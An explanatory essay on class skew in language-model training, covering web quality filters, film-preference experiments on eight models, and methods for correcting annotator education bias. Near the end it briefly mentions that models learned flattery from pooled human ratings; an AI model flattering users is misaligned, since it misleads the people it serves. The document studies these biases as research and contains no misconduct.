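Most pretraining text comes from the web. Much of the web is repeated boilerplate, stray code or abuse, so developers use automatic filters to pick out better pages. For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI trained a simple classifier to distinguish ordinary web pages from Wikipedia, books and pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had recommended. The more a page's words and phrases resembled those collections, the more likely it was to enter the training data.

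Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles that students at 1,410 American high schools published in their school newspapers between 2010 and 2019. For 968 schools, they compared the average score with official statistics on local education, house prices and other features of the area.

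Scores were higher where more adults had degrees, houses cost more and fewer people lived in the countryside. Each association was small. An increase of 17 percentage points in the share of graduates went with a rise of one point out of 100 in the average score, as did a doubling of house prices. But combined, the published estimates imply that a city school in an area where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical house costs $800,000 would score about 11 points higher than a school in a county that is 80% rural, where the figures are 15% and $100,000. Half of that gap comes from the rural location. Even so, all the features together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

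The evidence on wealth is weaker than the evidence on education. House prices no longer had a statistically significant association with the scores when the researchers added the racial make-up of each school to the analysis, or when they added the local Republican vote. All these measures also describe neighbourhoods, and nobody recorded the student writers' own backgrounds. The student who edits the paper at a school in a rich suburb may, for example, be a cleaner's daughter.

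Subject matter had a much stronger effect. Among opinion pieces, an article about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food, and an article about sport scored about 25 points higher. Articles that used "I" or "you" scored 5 points lower, and articles twice as long scored 9 points higher. Some of the difference between schools may therefore come from what their students write about. The choice of subject could depend on class, but favoring certain subjects is not the same as favoring educated prose.

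Gururangan and colleagues found that the filter's scores agreed poorly with other standards of quality, which weakens the possible defence that richer schools simply produce better writing. The scores did not differ significantly between articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets. On 12,100 essays from a test of English as a foreign language, they had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks, and the essay question mattered far more. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prize-winning non-fiction and novels, and even lower than amateur fan fiction.

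The poetry result also fits poorly with a simple version of Bourdieu's theory. Prize-winning poetry ranks high in legitimate taste, but the filter gave it low scores because it doesn't look like a newspaper or an encyclopaedia. The filter favoured one kind of respectable prose rather than high culture in general.

### Prestige and pay

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) came closer to identifying the class of individual writers. They collected "about" pages from 10.3 million websites and used software to extract what the owners said about themselves, including their occupations. They then took another page from each site and ran it through ten filters that developers had used for models such as GPT-3 and LLaMA. Four filters only checked whether the page was in English, and the other six assessed its quality.

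Five of the quality filters scored pages by their resemblance to a reference collection, such as Wikipedia. All five tended to give lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.23. Prestige, as measured by a survey of Americans, therefore accounted for about 3% to 5% of the variation in scores between occupations. Salary was significantly associated with only one filter's scores.

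This pattern recalls Bourdieu's distinction between people with a lot of culture and people with a lot of money. The filter modelled on GPT-3's placed 38% of pages by news correspondents and 34% of those by historians in its top tenth. It placed a third of pages by home inspectors and nearly a quarter of those by estate agents in its bottom tenth. A filter trained on Wikipedia alone favoured sopranos and conductors. A bias towards wealth would not produce this order, since a successful estate agent can earn far more than a historian.

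A simpler explanation is that Wikipedia has many articles about opera and few about inspecting houses. Lucy and colleagues found that a site's topic usually affected its score more than its location or whether an individual or an organisation ran it. They did not test whether prestige still mattered among pages on the same topic. They had also expected organisations, which can afford editors, to score higher than individuals, but found the opposite, so these filters were not mainly selecting for professional polish.

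### Later filters

These studies cover filters that developers had used by 2023, and later filters are often trained on different examples. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) still calls this kind of classifier a cornerstone of data processing. The basic design is still a small "high-quality" collection contrasted with the web, but who decides which pages are good has changed.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes an influential example. The researchers had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model, score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality. They trained a small classifier to predict those scores, ran it on 15 trillion tokens of web text, and kept only the pages that scored at least 3. This left 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the original. *EngGPT2* (2026) lists the resulting dataset, FineWeb-Edu, among its training data, and *Adapting English Quality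 Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) extends the classifier to other languages.

Bourdieu thought schools were central to deciding which culture counts as legitimate, so a filter for educational value is an obvious place to look for the effect he described. But the filter also has a practical justification. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu matched the final score of one trained on another public dataset while using almost ten times less text, perhaps because pages that explain things clearly teach a model more.

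Filters like this could also pass earlier annotators' preferences to a new model before its own annotators start work. Developers had trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on human preferences before it scored the pages, so annotators' judgments may have influenced which text later models learned from. *MiniCPM4* (2025) goes further and includes textbook-style passages written by language models among its filter's examples of good text.

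Other filters may favor different kinds of text. *SmolLM2* (2025) compares FineWeb-Edu with DCLM, another public dataset, and describes DCLM as more diverse and conversational. The SmolLM2 developers got good results from a mixture of the two. Outsiders don't know which filters companies used for most leading commercial models.

Little research has measured the class skew of these newer filters. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, still cites Gururangan and colleagues for the claim that filters favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) audits newer web data by region and finds that the amount of text on cultural topics varies more than a hundredfold, but it does not classify writers by occupation or education.

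### Eight models and 200 films

Filters affect whose writing a model learns from, and that writing contains judgments. Critics, for example, have published a great deal of praise for films that few people have seen. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, tested whether models' choices align more with critical acclaim or with box-office success.

Jee and Shaw chose 200 films. Eighty were critics' favourites missing from a list of the highest-earning films of all time, 80 were commercial hits missing from a list of the 1,000 most acclaimed films, and 40 were on both lists. They gave eight language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral the titles and years of two films at a time and asked which they preferred. Each model made 20,000 choices, which Jee and Shaw turned into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model.

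All eight models usually chose the acclaimed but little-seen film over the commercial hit, from 66% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 88% for GPT-5.4. *Pather Panchali*, a Bengali drama from 1955, came near the top of the combined ranking, and *Cars 2* and *The Angry Birds Movie* came near the bottom. A simple preference for widely discussed films should have favoured the hits, because the typical hit had about 313,000 votes on the film website IMDb, compared with 26,000 for the typical critics' favourite. The true preference may be stronger than these rates, because the procedure increasingly paired films with similar scores, which pushes the results towards 50%.

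In each company's pair of models, the larger one chose the critics' favourite more often, by 7 to 18 percentage points. This may be because larger models retain more about obscure films. Jee and Shaw tested this explanation with the 40 films that were both acclaimed and popular, about which even small models should retain plenty. At OpenAI and Mistral, the larger and smaller models differed by less than one point in how often they chose these films over the hits, so retaining more about obscure films could explain the effect of size there. At Anthropic and Alibaba, the larger models chose these films more often, by 11.5 and 8.5 points, so something else must differ between the larger and smaller models, possibly their post-training.

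### Visibility, audience ratings and acclaim

Critics' favourites tend to be older and less widely discussed than hits, and the people who do see them often rate them highly. Jee and Shaw used regression, which estimates how each feature is associated with a film's score when the others are held equal, and added the features in stages. The first two rows of the table each compare one group's average score with that of the 40 films on both lists, in standard deviations. The third row is the first minus the second.

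| | Groups only | Adding release era | Adding number of IMDb votes | Adding IMDb rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critics' favourites | −0.22 | −0.14 | +0.64 | +0.55 |
| Commercial hits | −1.19 | −1.14 | −0.80 | −0.15 |
| Favourites minus hits | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.44 | 0.70 |
| Variation explained | 27.0% | 30.0% | 40.5% | 54.0% |

The analysis uses a film's number of votes as a proxy for its visibility. Models tended to choose widely discussed films, which put the critics' favourites at a disadvantage. Once the analysis controls for visibility, the critics' favourites move ahead of films that both critics and the public had embraced. Models also ranked many hits low, but adding the audience rating removes most of this penalty, because ordinary viewers had not rated those films very highly either.

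With visibility and rating held equal, critics' favourites still scored 0.70 standard deviations above hits. That is about three-quarters of the original gap and the study's best evidence that acclaim matters in its own right. But the calculation depends on comparable films, and there are hardly any. The typical film on both lists had 47 times as many votes as the typical critics' favourite, so the regression has to extrapolate to estimate how an obscure critics' favourite would score if it were famous. IMDb ratings are also an imperfect measure of popular taste, because people who choose to watch and rate a Bengali drama from 1955 are not typical filmgoers.

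The statistical tests overstate the certainty of the results because the analysis treats 1,600 scores as independent, although they come from eight models judging the same 200 films. If the models' rankings were identical, the correct standard errors would be about 2.8 times larger. The advantage of critics' favourites over films on both lists would still be statistically significant after this extreme correction, but the remaining penalty for hits would not.

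Jee and Shaw consider whether models mark films down for commercial success, much as Bryson's tolerant listeners still rejected the music of the least educated. They also offer less dramatic explanations. Box-office success may add nothing once critics approve of a film, or the training data may contain too little about obscure films to reflect their full reputation. A forced choice also can't show whether a model favors one film or rejects the other. A model might choose *Yojimbo* over *Cars 2* because critics praised the samurai film or because they mocked the cartoon.

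The study measured acclaim rather than class, and the connection between them depends on surveys Jee and Shaw cite, which show that art-house cinema draws its audience mainly from professionals and graduates. The study also had no human comparison group. Many people might also choose the film they know to be a classic when they have seen neither, so the results do not show how far the models' choices differ from the public's.

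### Choosing for oneself and for other people

The ranking changed greatly when Jee and Shaw asked for a recommendation instead of a preference. They told the four larger models, "You are recommending a film to a general audience", and asked which film they would recommend. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of only about 0.3 with the preference rankings. Rewording the preference question, for instance by asking which film was closer to the model's taste, changed the rankings much less, with correlations of about 0.85.

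The models had therefore learned something about what suits a wide audience as well as what critics admire, and the wording determined which they applied. Someone who asks a chatbot for a film to watch with the family may never see the critics' ranking. A request for the "best" films of a decade is less clear, and Jee and Shaw worry that the critics' standard may affect such answers unnoticed.

In *The sociocultural roots of artificial conversations*, Rama and Airoldi (2025) used Bourdieu's ideas to study this kind of social knowledge in 39 interviews with ChatGPT, Gemini and Replika, a companion chatbot. They asked the chatbots to play people in different occupations, including humanities professors, computer scientists, construction workers and hairdressers. The tastes and lifestyles the chatbots gave these characters varied systematically with class, although each chatbot's design also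 affected the answers.

This is evidence that the chatbots can represent class tastes, not that they prefer one of them. A novelist can write a convincing professor and a convincing builder while revealing little about their own tastes. The chatbots' portrayals may also be inaccurate. Bassignana and colleagues found that telling a model a writer's social status often produced a caricature.

A chatbot needs to represent several tastes to help a hairdresser and a professor equally well. The skew that matters for preference labels appears when nobody has specified a taste and the model must default to one. Jee and Shaw's preference question is closer to this situation than the interviews are, although choosing between film titles is still very different from choosing how to write an answer.

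### The same comparisons before and after post-training

Jee and Shaw leave open whether the preference for acclaimed films comes from the pretraining text, from annotators, or from both. All eight models had been through both pretraining and post-training before the experiment, so a preference from either stage would look the same. Comparing small and large models doesn't settle the question, because companies may post-train them differently.

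Some indirect evidence suggests that class preferences can come from text. Jee and Shaw cite a 2019 study of word embeddings, which are numerical representations of words that a program learns from the other words that appear near them. "Golf" was closer to words for affluence, and "boxing" was closer to words for poverty. No annotator had taught the program this, so text alone can carry class associations, although an association is not the same as a preference.

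Pretraining text is also a more likely source of knowledge about particular films than preference labels are. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label samples of public training data for cultural content, such as food, customs and social norms. They found such content in 65% of the pretraining texts, but in only 18% of the requests in a preference dataset and under 1% of those in a dataset for training models to reason. These figures are rough, because the pretraining sample covered 80 languages and the program's labels agreed only weakly with those of human judges in English. Preference labels on other subjects could also train a model to favour prestigious answers in general, which might then affect its answers about films.

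A direct test would give the same film pairs to one model before and after post-training. Companies seldom release the earlier versions of their best models, but some open projects, such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, publish a version from each stage. Researchers would present every pair in both orders, to cancel any habit of choosing option A, and convert the probability P that the model gives to the acclaimed film into log-odds, ℓ = log(P / (1 − P)). In Halpern and colleagues' idealised case, training adds βd to the log-odds, which is the reward gap multiplied by the strength of training:

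ℓ(after) = ℓ(before) + βd

The term ℓ(before) is the model's preference after pretraining, and βd is what post-training added. If P rose from 70% to 85%, the log-odds would rise from 0.85 to 1.73, so the two stages would have contributed about equally. If P was already 85% before post-training and stayed there, pretraining could explain the preference without any effect from annotators.

Post-training could also weaken a preference, in which case βd would be negative. *Autocompleting inequality* argues from developers' documents that companies use human judgment to reshape the inequality their models reproduce, and that their main motive is commercial. A company with a mass audience has good commercial reason to weaken any snobbish preferences in its chatbot.

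As with the poll answers, a model that only became more certain could seem to have changed its preferences. Doubling all its log-odds would raise a 70% preference to 84% without changing which films it favoured. Researchers could check for this by including questions that don't involve taste, such as which of two films is longer. If the log-odds on those questions also doubled, the apparent change in taste would probably be a change in certainty.

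A pretrained model's preference is also hard to measure, because the model continues whatever document it is given. It might favour *Yojimbo* after the opening of a critic's essay and *Cars 2* after a post on a parents' forum. Researchers would have to try many openings, and might find that the model has no single preference. If so, post-training would select one of the tastes already present in the pretraining text and make it the default. Both stages would be necessary to produce that preference, so it would make little sense to ask what share came from each.

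Christian and colleagues made this kind of comparison for values other than class. The difference between Llama and Gemma over words for achievement and words for relationships appeared in the pretrained models and remained after post-training. When the researchers trained reward models from the two families, the difference was largest at the start, narrowed, and levelled off about a third of the way through training. A pair of reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 preferences still showed a striking gap, possibly because their training method preserved more of the original model. If class tastes behave in the same way, preference labels would adjust what a model learned from text but not replace it.

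A change after post-training would still not show that annotators' class caused it, because preference labels are only one part of post-training. Researchers would need to test the model after each step. They could then train one copy of a pretrained model on labels from people with degrees and another on labels from people without, as Ali and colleagues did with other social groups. If the copies made different choices, the annotators' education would be a likely cause. If they made the same choices, the labels might have had no effect, or the annotators without degrees might have deferred to legitimate taste. To tell which, researchers would also have to compare both copies with the original model.

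The test should also include pairs of newly written answers that give the same information in plain and ornate prose. These answers have no reputation, so a model can't rely on one as it can with a famous film, whose reputation it can learn from text without any sense of what makes the film good.

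## Attempts to correct the skew and what each assumes

If tests traced a class preference to the labels, developers could try to correct it without hiring new labelers. The simplest method is reweighting, or counting some groups' labels more than others' so that each group's share of the total weight matches its share of a chosen population.

### What reweighting costs

In the earlier example, group E (people with a university education) made up 80% of the pool but 40% of the population, and group L (people without one) made up the rest. A label's weight is its group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. That gives 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 for E and 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 for L, and training multiplies each label's term in the loss by its weight. If 70% of E and 20% of L choose answer A, the weighted vote for A from 100 labels is

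(80 × 0.5 × 0.7 + 20 × 3 × 0.2) / 100 = 0.40

This is the population's vote, so the reward gap changes from +0.41 to −0.41 and the reward model correctly favours B.

The correction makes the result less precise. If the labels are independent and all have the same variance s², a weighted average has variance s² × Σw² / (Σw)². An ordinary average of n labels has variance s² / n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of unweighted labels that would be equally precise:

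effective n = (Σw)² / Σw²

Here the weights add up to 100 and their squares add up to 80 × 0.25 + 20 × 9 = 200, so the effective sample size is 10,000 / 200 = 50. The 100 labels the company paid for therefore carry as much information as 50 equally weighted ones. L's 20 labels account for 180 of the 200 in the denominator, so most of the uncertainty comes from them.

The loss in effective sample size rises steeply as a group becomes scarcer. Only two of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey had no degree, so weighting those 19 to the same population would leave an effective sample of about five.

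If nobody in the pool belongs to L, the weight would be 0.6 / 0, which is undefined. A milder, easily overlooked version of this problem is that annotators without degrees who have passed a writing test may have different tastes from most people without degrees. A weight of 3 makes each of these annotators stand in for people who would have failed the test. Reweighting assumes that the annotators in each group have the same preferences as the group's members outside the pool.

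Weighting also assumes that the labels express the annotators' own preferences. In the earlier example of deference, weighting only reduces the vote for A from 69% to 67%, although most of L would have chosen B for themselves. The company loses half its information and still trains the model towards the wrong answer. The result is similar if annotators apply their employer's standard.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should check whether labels reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them. They would exclude or down-weight labels that don't, and reword questions that annotators interpret differently. But their main checks detect inconsistency, so they can miss an annotator who consistently defers to educated taste.

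A developer also needs to know the direction of the skew. The reward models that Elle tested matched less-educated respondents best on opinion polls, so giving more weight to the labels of less-educated annotators might increase a skew.

### Why education is hard to balance

Recruiting a balanced pool would avoid the loss of precision. Zhang, Milli and colleagues, a team mostly at Meta, tried this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). They asked their supplier for a pool of annotators that matched each country's users of generative AI in age, gender, ethnicity and education. Their open dataset, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

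The first round missed those targets, so the team ran a second round aimed at under-represented groups. They then selected 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. They had planned to balance education too, but it was the hardest trait to balance, and they left it out. The table gives the percentages at each end of the educational scale. The first two columns of figures include people who went on to graduate study.

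| Country | Finished post-secondary education, all annotators | Same, balanced subset | Secondary education at most, all annotators | Same, balanced subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 74.1 | 73.2 | 16.6 | 16.3 |
| France | 77.4 | 78.7 | 6.5 | 8.4 |
| India | 81.7 | 73.8 | 14.9 | 22.5 |
| Italy | 74.5 | 71.4 | 15.8 | 15.5 |
| United States | 77.1 | 76.5 | 8.2 | 9.4 |

Balancing the other traits barely changed the mix of education levels, except in India. A dataset can therefore match a country by age, gender and ethnicity and still consist mostly of graduates. Zhang and colleagues warn readers not to treat the subset as fully representative.

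The researchers give two reasons why education was difficult to balance. People who do this kind of work tend to be well educated, and every annotator needed some English because the instructions and the explanations that auditors read were in English. The researchers also ran a survey in which they could balance education. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the five countries, matched to each nation by education and other traits. Participants chose among four answers to everyday requests and could do so in their own language.

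Annotators had a more demanding job. They had to complete ten training tasks, pass attention tests and justify some of their choices in writing for auditors to grade. The team removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed these checks. Many were probably careless, but someone who knows which answer they like but cannot explain why in good English might also fail.

To prevent deference, the instructions told annotators to rely only on their own opinion and ignore what the company or other people might value. These instructions came much closer to asking about personal taste than OpenAI's did, although they still came from an employer who was checking the work. Only a comparison with different wording could show whether they changed anyone's choices.

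Because the dataset records education, other researchers could weight it by education, which its creators did not do. About 150 of the American annotators had not finished post-secondary education, enough for a rough correction. The researchers would first have to choose which population the weighted sample should match. Zhang and colleagues aimed to match current users of generative AI, who may be better educated than the public. Weighting to users leaves out people who don't use the models because the models do not suit them.

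Even a perfectly balanced pool of annotators can choose only among the answers it is shown. Developers usually generate these candidates independently, and Zhang and colleagues found that the results are very similar. On average across the models they tested, only 15% of sets of four answers included one that expressed traditional values. The figure rose to 60% when they asked a model to write four answers together, with diverse values. In a training experiment, GPT-4o chose answers according to a fixed set of values. Models trained on its choices usually learned those values well when the candidates were the more varied ones, but learned little of them when the candidates were generated independently.

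The experiment was about values, but the same problem could affect style. If all four answers have the same polished prose, nobody can show a preference for plain writing by choosing among them, and weighting the choices differently cannot recover that preference.

### Methods that do without recorded groups

Developers often don't know their annotators' class, and class may not be the division that matters most. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, look for groups in the labels themselves. (They are not the team that compared trained writers with general readers.) Their method starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices. It retrains each reward model on the labels of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups settle. The language model π then trains on this objective:

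maximise over π: (the lowest F_u(π) among all groups u) − λ × drift

F_u(π) is the average score that group u's reward model gives to the language model's answers, and the last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training is therefore directed at improving the answers for whichever group is currently worst served.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested MaxMin-RLHF on annotators simulated by GPT-4, divided into two groups with contrasting preferences. When one group was ten times as large as the other, a single reward model predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. They then trained language models and had GPT-4 compare their answers to 50 requests with the starting model's. Averaged over three pairs of groups, the minority's win rate was 45% with a single reward model trained on the unbalanced data and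 57% with MaxMin-RLHF. The majority's rate hardly differed, at 55% and 57%.

Much of that improvement may have come from the data, because the MaxMin models appear to have been trained on data from equal numbers of annotators in each group. A single reward model trained on equal numbers gave the minority a win rate of 53%, so the method itself added about four points, which could easily be chance with so few requests.

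A deeper problem is that the objective compares scores between groups, and preference labels do not put those scores on a common scale. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, adding one point to every score in E's reward model changes none of its predictions, but it can change which group counts as worst served. In the running example, A's lead over B is +0.85 for E and −1.39 for L. If each group's two scores average zero, and we ignore the drift penalty, the best policy is to write A half the time. Adding a point to both of E's scores makes E look well served already, and the best policy is then to write A about 5% of the time. The annotators' choices cannot determine the zero point, so somebody has to choose it.

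The groups MaxMin-RLHF finds may also have nothing to do with class. If the smallest group were a few poets with unusual tastes, the method could give them priority over everyone else. But researchers could use the grouping step alone, then check whether the groups differ in education or parents' occupations. That would be a stricter test than starting with social classes and looking for differences between them.

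Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, does not try to identify groups at all. Instead of a single score, it gives each answer a range of scores, described in one version by an average μ and a spread σ, and predicts choices with the formula

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer that some people love and others hate should get a large spread, while one that everybody finds mediocre should get a small one. On a single pair, a 60% vote is compatible with a small difference in averages and small spreads, or with differences and spreads ten times as large. The model can tell these apart only by comparing each answer with several others.

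Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise the disagreement in a dataset with r², the share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves explain:

r² = variance of μ / (variance of μ + average of σ²)

The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's preference data, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The resulting value was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone, and 0.53 for both together. The method detected that the labels followed two standards without being given that information.

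Developers can then avoid divisive answers by ranking each answer by a score near the bottom of its range instead of by its average score. In tests with prompts designed to trick a model into harmful replies, a standard reward model preferred the harmful reply 25% of the time. A version of the new method that ranked answers by these low scores preferred the harmful reply 13% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell by only two points.

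This caution makes sense for safety but is less attractive for taste, where it would favour prose that nobody dislikes much. A large spread also doesn't show who disagrees or why, since class taste, different readings of the instructions and careless clicking could all produce one. The experiments did not group annotators by income or any other social trait.

### Predicting how each annotator would choose

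*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that lets a designer decide openly whose votes count. A model uses the past ratings and recorded traits, including education, of each of 17,280 annotators to predict how that person would rate a comment's toxicity. The designer sets the make-up of a jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws many such juries from the annotators, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and reports the median of those averages.

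In the running example, a jury of twelve would be expected to favour A with eight graduates and B with seven. Gordon and colleagues built a tool that searches for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. A company could use the tool to see which of its decisions depend on the education of the people it asked.

On a scale from 0 to 4, a model with no information about the annotators mispredicted individual ratings by 0.90 points on average. Adding the annotators' social groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their individual histories reduced it to 0.61. Social groups therefore accounted for less than a third of the improvement, in line with the limited success of other attempts to predict ratings from background.

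Eighteen moderators of online communities designed their own juries. These juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members found in the original data, and they changed 14% of the system's decisions. The moderators could allot seats by gender, race and politics but not by education, although the dataset recorded it. The system also cannot fill seats from a group with too few annotators, so it cannot represent people who were never recruited as annotators.

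A company could go further and give every user a separate reward model. One technique, LoRe, learns a small set of scoring patterns shared by everybody and gives each person a different mixture of them. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, divide that mixture into a part common to the whole population and a personal part:

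score for user u = e · V(w + δ_u)

In this formula, e is a list of numbers representing the request and answer, and V contains the scoring patterns. The common mixture of those patterns is w, and δ_u is user u's departure from it. Setting δ_u to zero for every user shows how much the personal part contributes.

Eldagla and colleagues found that the personal part of the model contributed nothing measurable for 200 English-speaking annotators from Community Alignment. The full model predicted about 67% of choices, compared with 64% for the reward model they started from, but removing every personal part changed the accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The personal part didn't help with the 37 people who had at least 250 comparisons each, and it made predictions slightly worse for new users with only five. They found no reliable benefit on PRISM either. LoRe itself did worse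 than the starting model on Community Alignment, and its developers told Eldagla and colleagues that a bug had affected LoRe's higher published figures.

The method can find personal preferences when they are strong. In artificial data with planted tastes, a user's own scoring pattern predicted their choices about 40 percentage points better than another user's did. Planting a preference in PRISM raised accuracy from 54% to 83%, so the annotators' real differences must have been weaker, or of a kind the starting model's numbers do not capture.

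*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that ordinary reward models picked the answer that suited a particular user 70 to 75% of the time without any information about that user. It suggests that this happens because many personal wishes overlap with common standards such as a clear structure.

This suggests that personalisation may not remove a class skew. The common part is fitted to the annotators in the pool, and those who supply more labels have more influence on it. If most annotators are graduates, their shared taste will look like the population's, and a user without a degree will get it by default. Comparing the average personal part of annotators with and without degrees could reveal a class difference too weak to help predict one person's choices, but Eldagla and colleagues interpreted personal parts only in their artificial data.

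*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) combines the two approaches by using personalised reward models as candidate jurors. The jury can represent only as much variety as those models have learned.

### Recording an annotator's class

The methods differ in how much they need to know about the people who made the labels.

| Method | Information needed about annotators | Class, education or income in the tests described |
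|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Each person's group, and the group's share of the population | Community Alignment recorded education but did not balance it |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Which labels came from the same person | None, since GPT-4 simulated the annotators |
| Distributional preference learning | Nothing | None |
| Jury learning | Which labels came from the same person, and the traits used to allot seats | Education helped to predict ratings, but moderators could not allot seats by it |
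| Personalised reward models | Which labels came from the same person, and some labels from each new user | None, although both datasets record education |

None of these tests used education to correct a skew, and none used annotators' income or parents' occupations at all. Asking about income and parents' occupations would make annotators easier to identify. Four age bands, two genders, five ethnic groups and four levels of education already make 160 combinations for Community Alignment's 672 American annotators. Adding five categories of parents' occupation would make 800 combinations, more than the number of annotators. Many annotators would then be the only person with their combination of traits, and their published conversations may touch on religion, family or politics. Zhang and colleagues told annotators to leave out names and addresses, but someone could still recognise a person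 by a rare combination of traits.

If a company kept the class data private and published only the weights, the weights would still reveal some of that data. In the running example, anyone who sees a weight of 3 knows that the annotator has no degree.

Classifying annotators by class is at least as hard. In a pool full of graduates, weighting by education would reduce the influence of a graduate whose parents were cleaners, while weighting by parents' occupation would probably increase it. Bourdieu's theory gives reasons to consider both measures but no method for combining them. Annotators may also have a motive to misreport their background. The supplier for Community Alignment set hourly pay between $28 and $90 according to country and education, which would reward an annotator for claiming a higher qualification.

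### Three roles for annotators

Correcting the skew is worthwhile only if a company ought to follow the population's preferences. Coyne argues that whether a company ought to do so depends on the role annotators are meant to play. They may extend the designers' judgment (the extension model). They may give evidence, either about facts or about what a community prefers. Or they may hold authority, in which case their choice gives the company a reason to act because of whom they represent, whether or not the choice is correct.

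If annotators extend the designers' judgment, a pool with twice the population's share of graduates is acceptable as long as the annotators choose as the designers would. Coyne thinks complaints about representation are misplaced in this case. If annotators instead give evidence about facts, such as a safe dose, graduates may dominate the pool as long as they know more. Coyne adds that people often understand best how a decision could harm them, so such a pool may need members from many backgrounds, though not in proportion to their share of the population.

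If labels are meant to measure what a community prefers, a pool with too many graduates gives a biased measurement. The bias matters only to the extent that it changes the vote, and reweighting is a sensible remedy. If annotators instead have the authority to decide for everyone, the skew is a fault even on questions where graduates and other people agree, because the pool's only claim to that authority is that it is a random and representative sample. Reweighting could correct the count, but most people without degrees would still have had less chance of being chosen to take part.

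Whether deference is a problem also depends on how the labels are used. It makes them less reliable as evidence of what people like. But if annotators have the authority to decide, they may be entitled to follow the judgment of someone better read, as voters sometimes do, provided they aren't doing so because they fear failing a check.

Coyne's scheme also exposes methods that mix incompatible roles. A company that recruits a cross-section of the public and then dismisses people who disagree with its researchers no longer has a cross-section. Jury learning is harder to classify. Coyne treats it as an example of authority, but the designer decides the jury's makeup, and the moderators deliberately departed from proportional representation. Many did so to include the groups that the comments attacked, which looks more like seeking evidence from people who know the harm.

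Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions, each decided by different people. Experts would judge factual accuracy, the community's views would determine what is offensive, and a representative body would decide how a model handles political controversy. Style would be mainly up to the designers. Coyne argues that there is no correct answer about whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, and that a company has a legitimate interest in how its product speaks to people.

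This puts tone and form, where Bourdieu's theory predicts the largest class differences, in the area where Coyne finds a class skew least objectionable. The argument is persuasive for a product with many rivals, just as a newspaper may choose its own house style. It is weaker if a few companies' models help write a large share of a society's letters, essays and reports. Teachers and employers could then judge everyone else's writing by the models' style, and people might accept that style as simply good writing. That would be an example of what Bourdieu called symbolic power. Much depends on whether users can easily get a different style, and whether those who dislike the default know they can ask for one.

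Style is also hard to separate from other qualities, because an annotator who records one overall preference may be responding to accuracy, clarity and tone at once. Asking about each separately would help, but someone must then decide how much each answer counts, and Coyne does not say who should.

### Experts or a cross-section

Expert standards can be defended without snobbery. Experts notice errors that other people miss, and a popular vote can reward things that serve users badly, such as the flattery that models learned from PRISM's pooled ratings. Legitimate language is also useful to people who did not grow up with it. A job applicant needs a letter that the employer will respect, and a model that had learned only the applicant's own taste could harm them. In the British and American survey of chatbot users, people of every class asked for help with editing, so demand for this standard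 exists outside the elite.

People may need a standard for a particular purpose without preferring it everywhere. An expert can say what an employer expects in a letter, but has no special knowledge of whether a tired parent would rather read a plain paragraph or an elegant one. Experts who agree may have learned the same rules at similar schools, so their agreement alone doesn't show that other readers are mistaken. If a company lets the same kind of people decide every question, their errors will tend to affect the same users each time.

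The two groups could often judge different things. For an answer that explains a diagnosis, doctors could check the facts while people with varied schooling judged whether they could follow it. Researchers could also question those readers about the diagnosis afterwards to find out which version they had understood, even if they had rated the more learned-sounding one higher.
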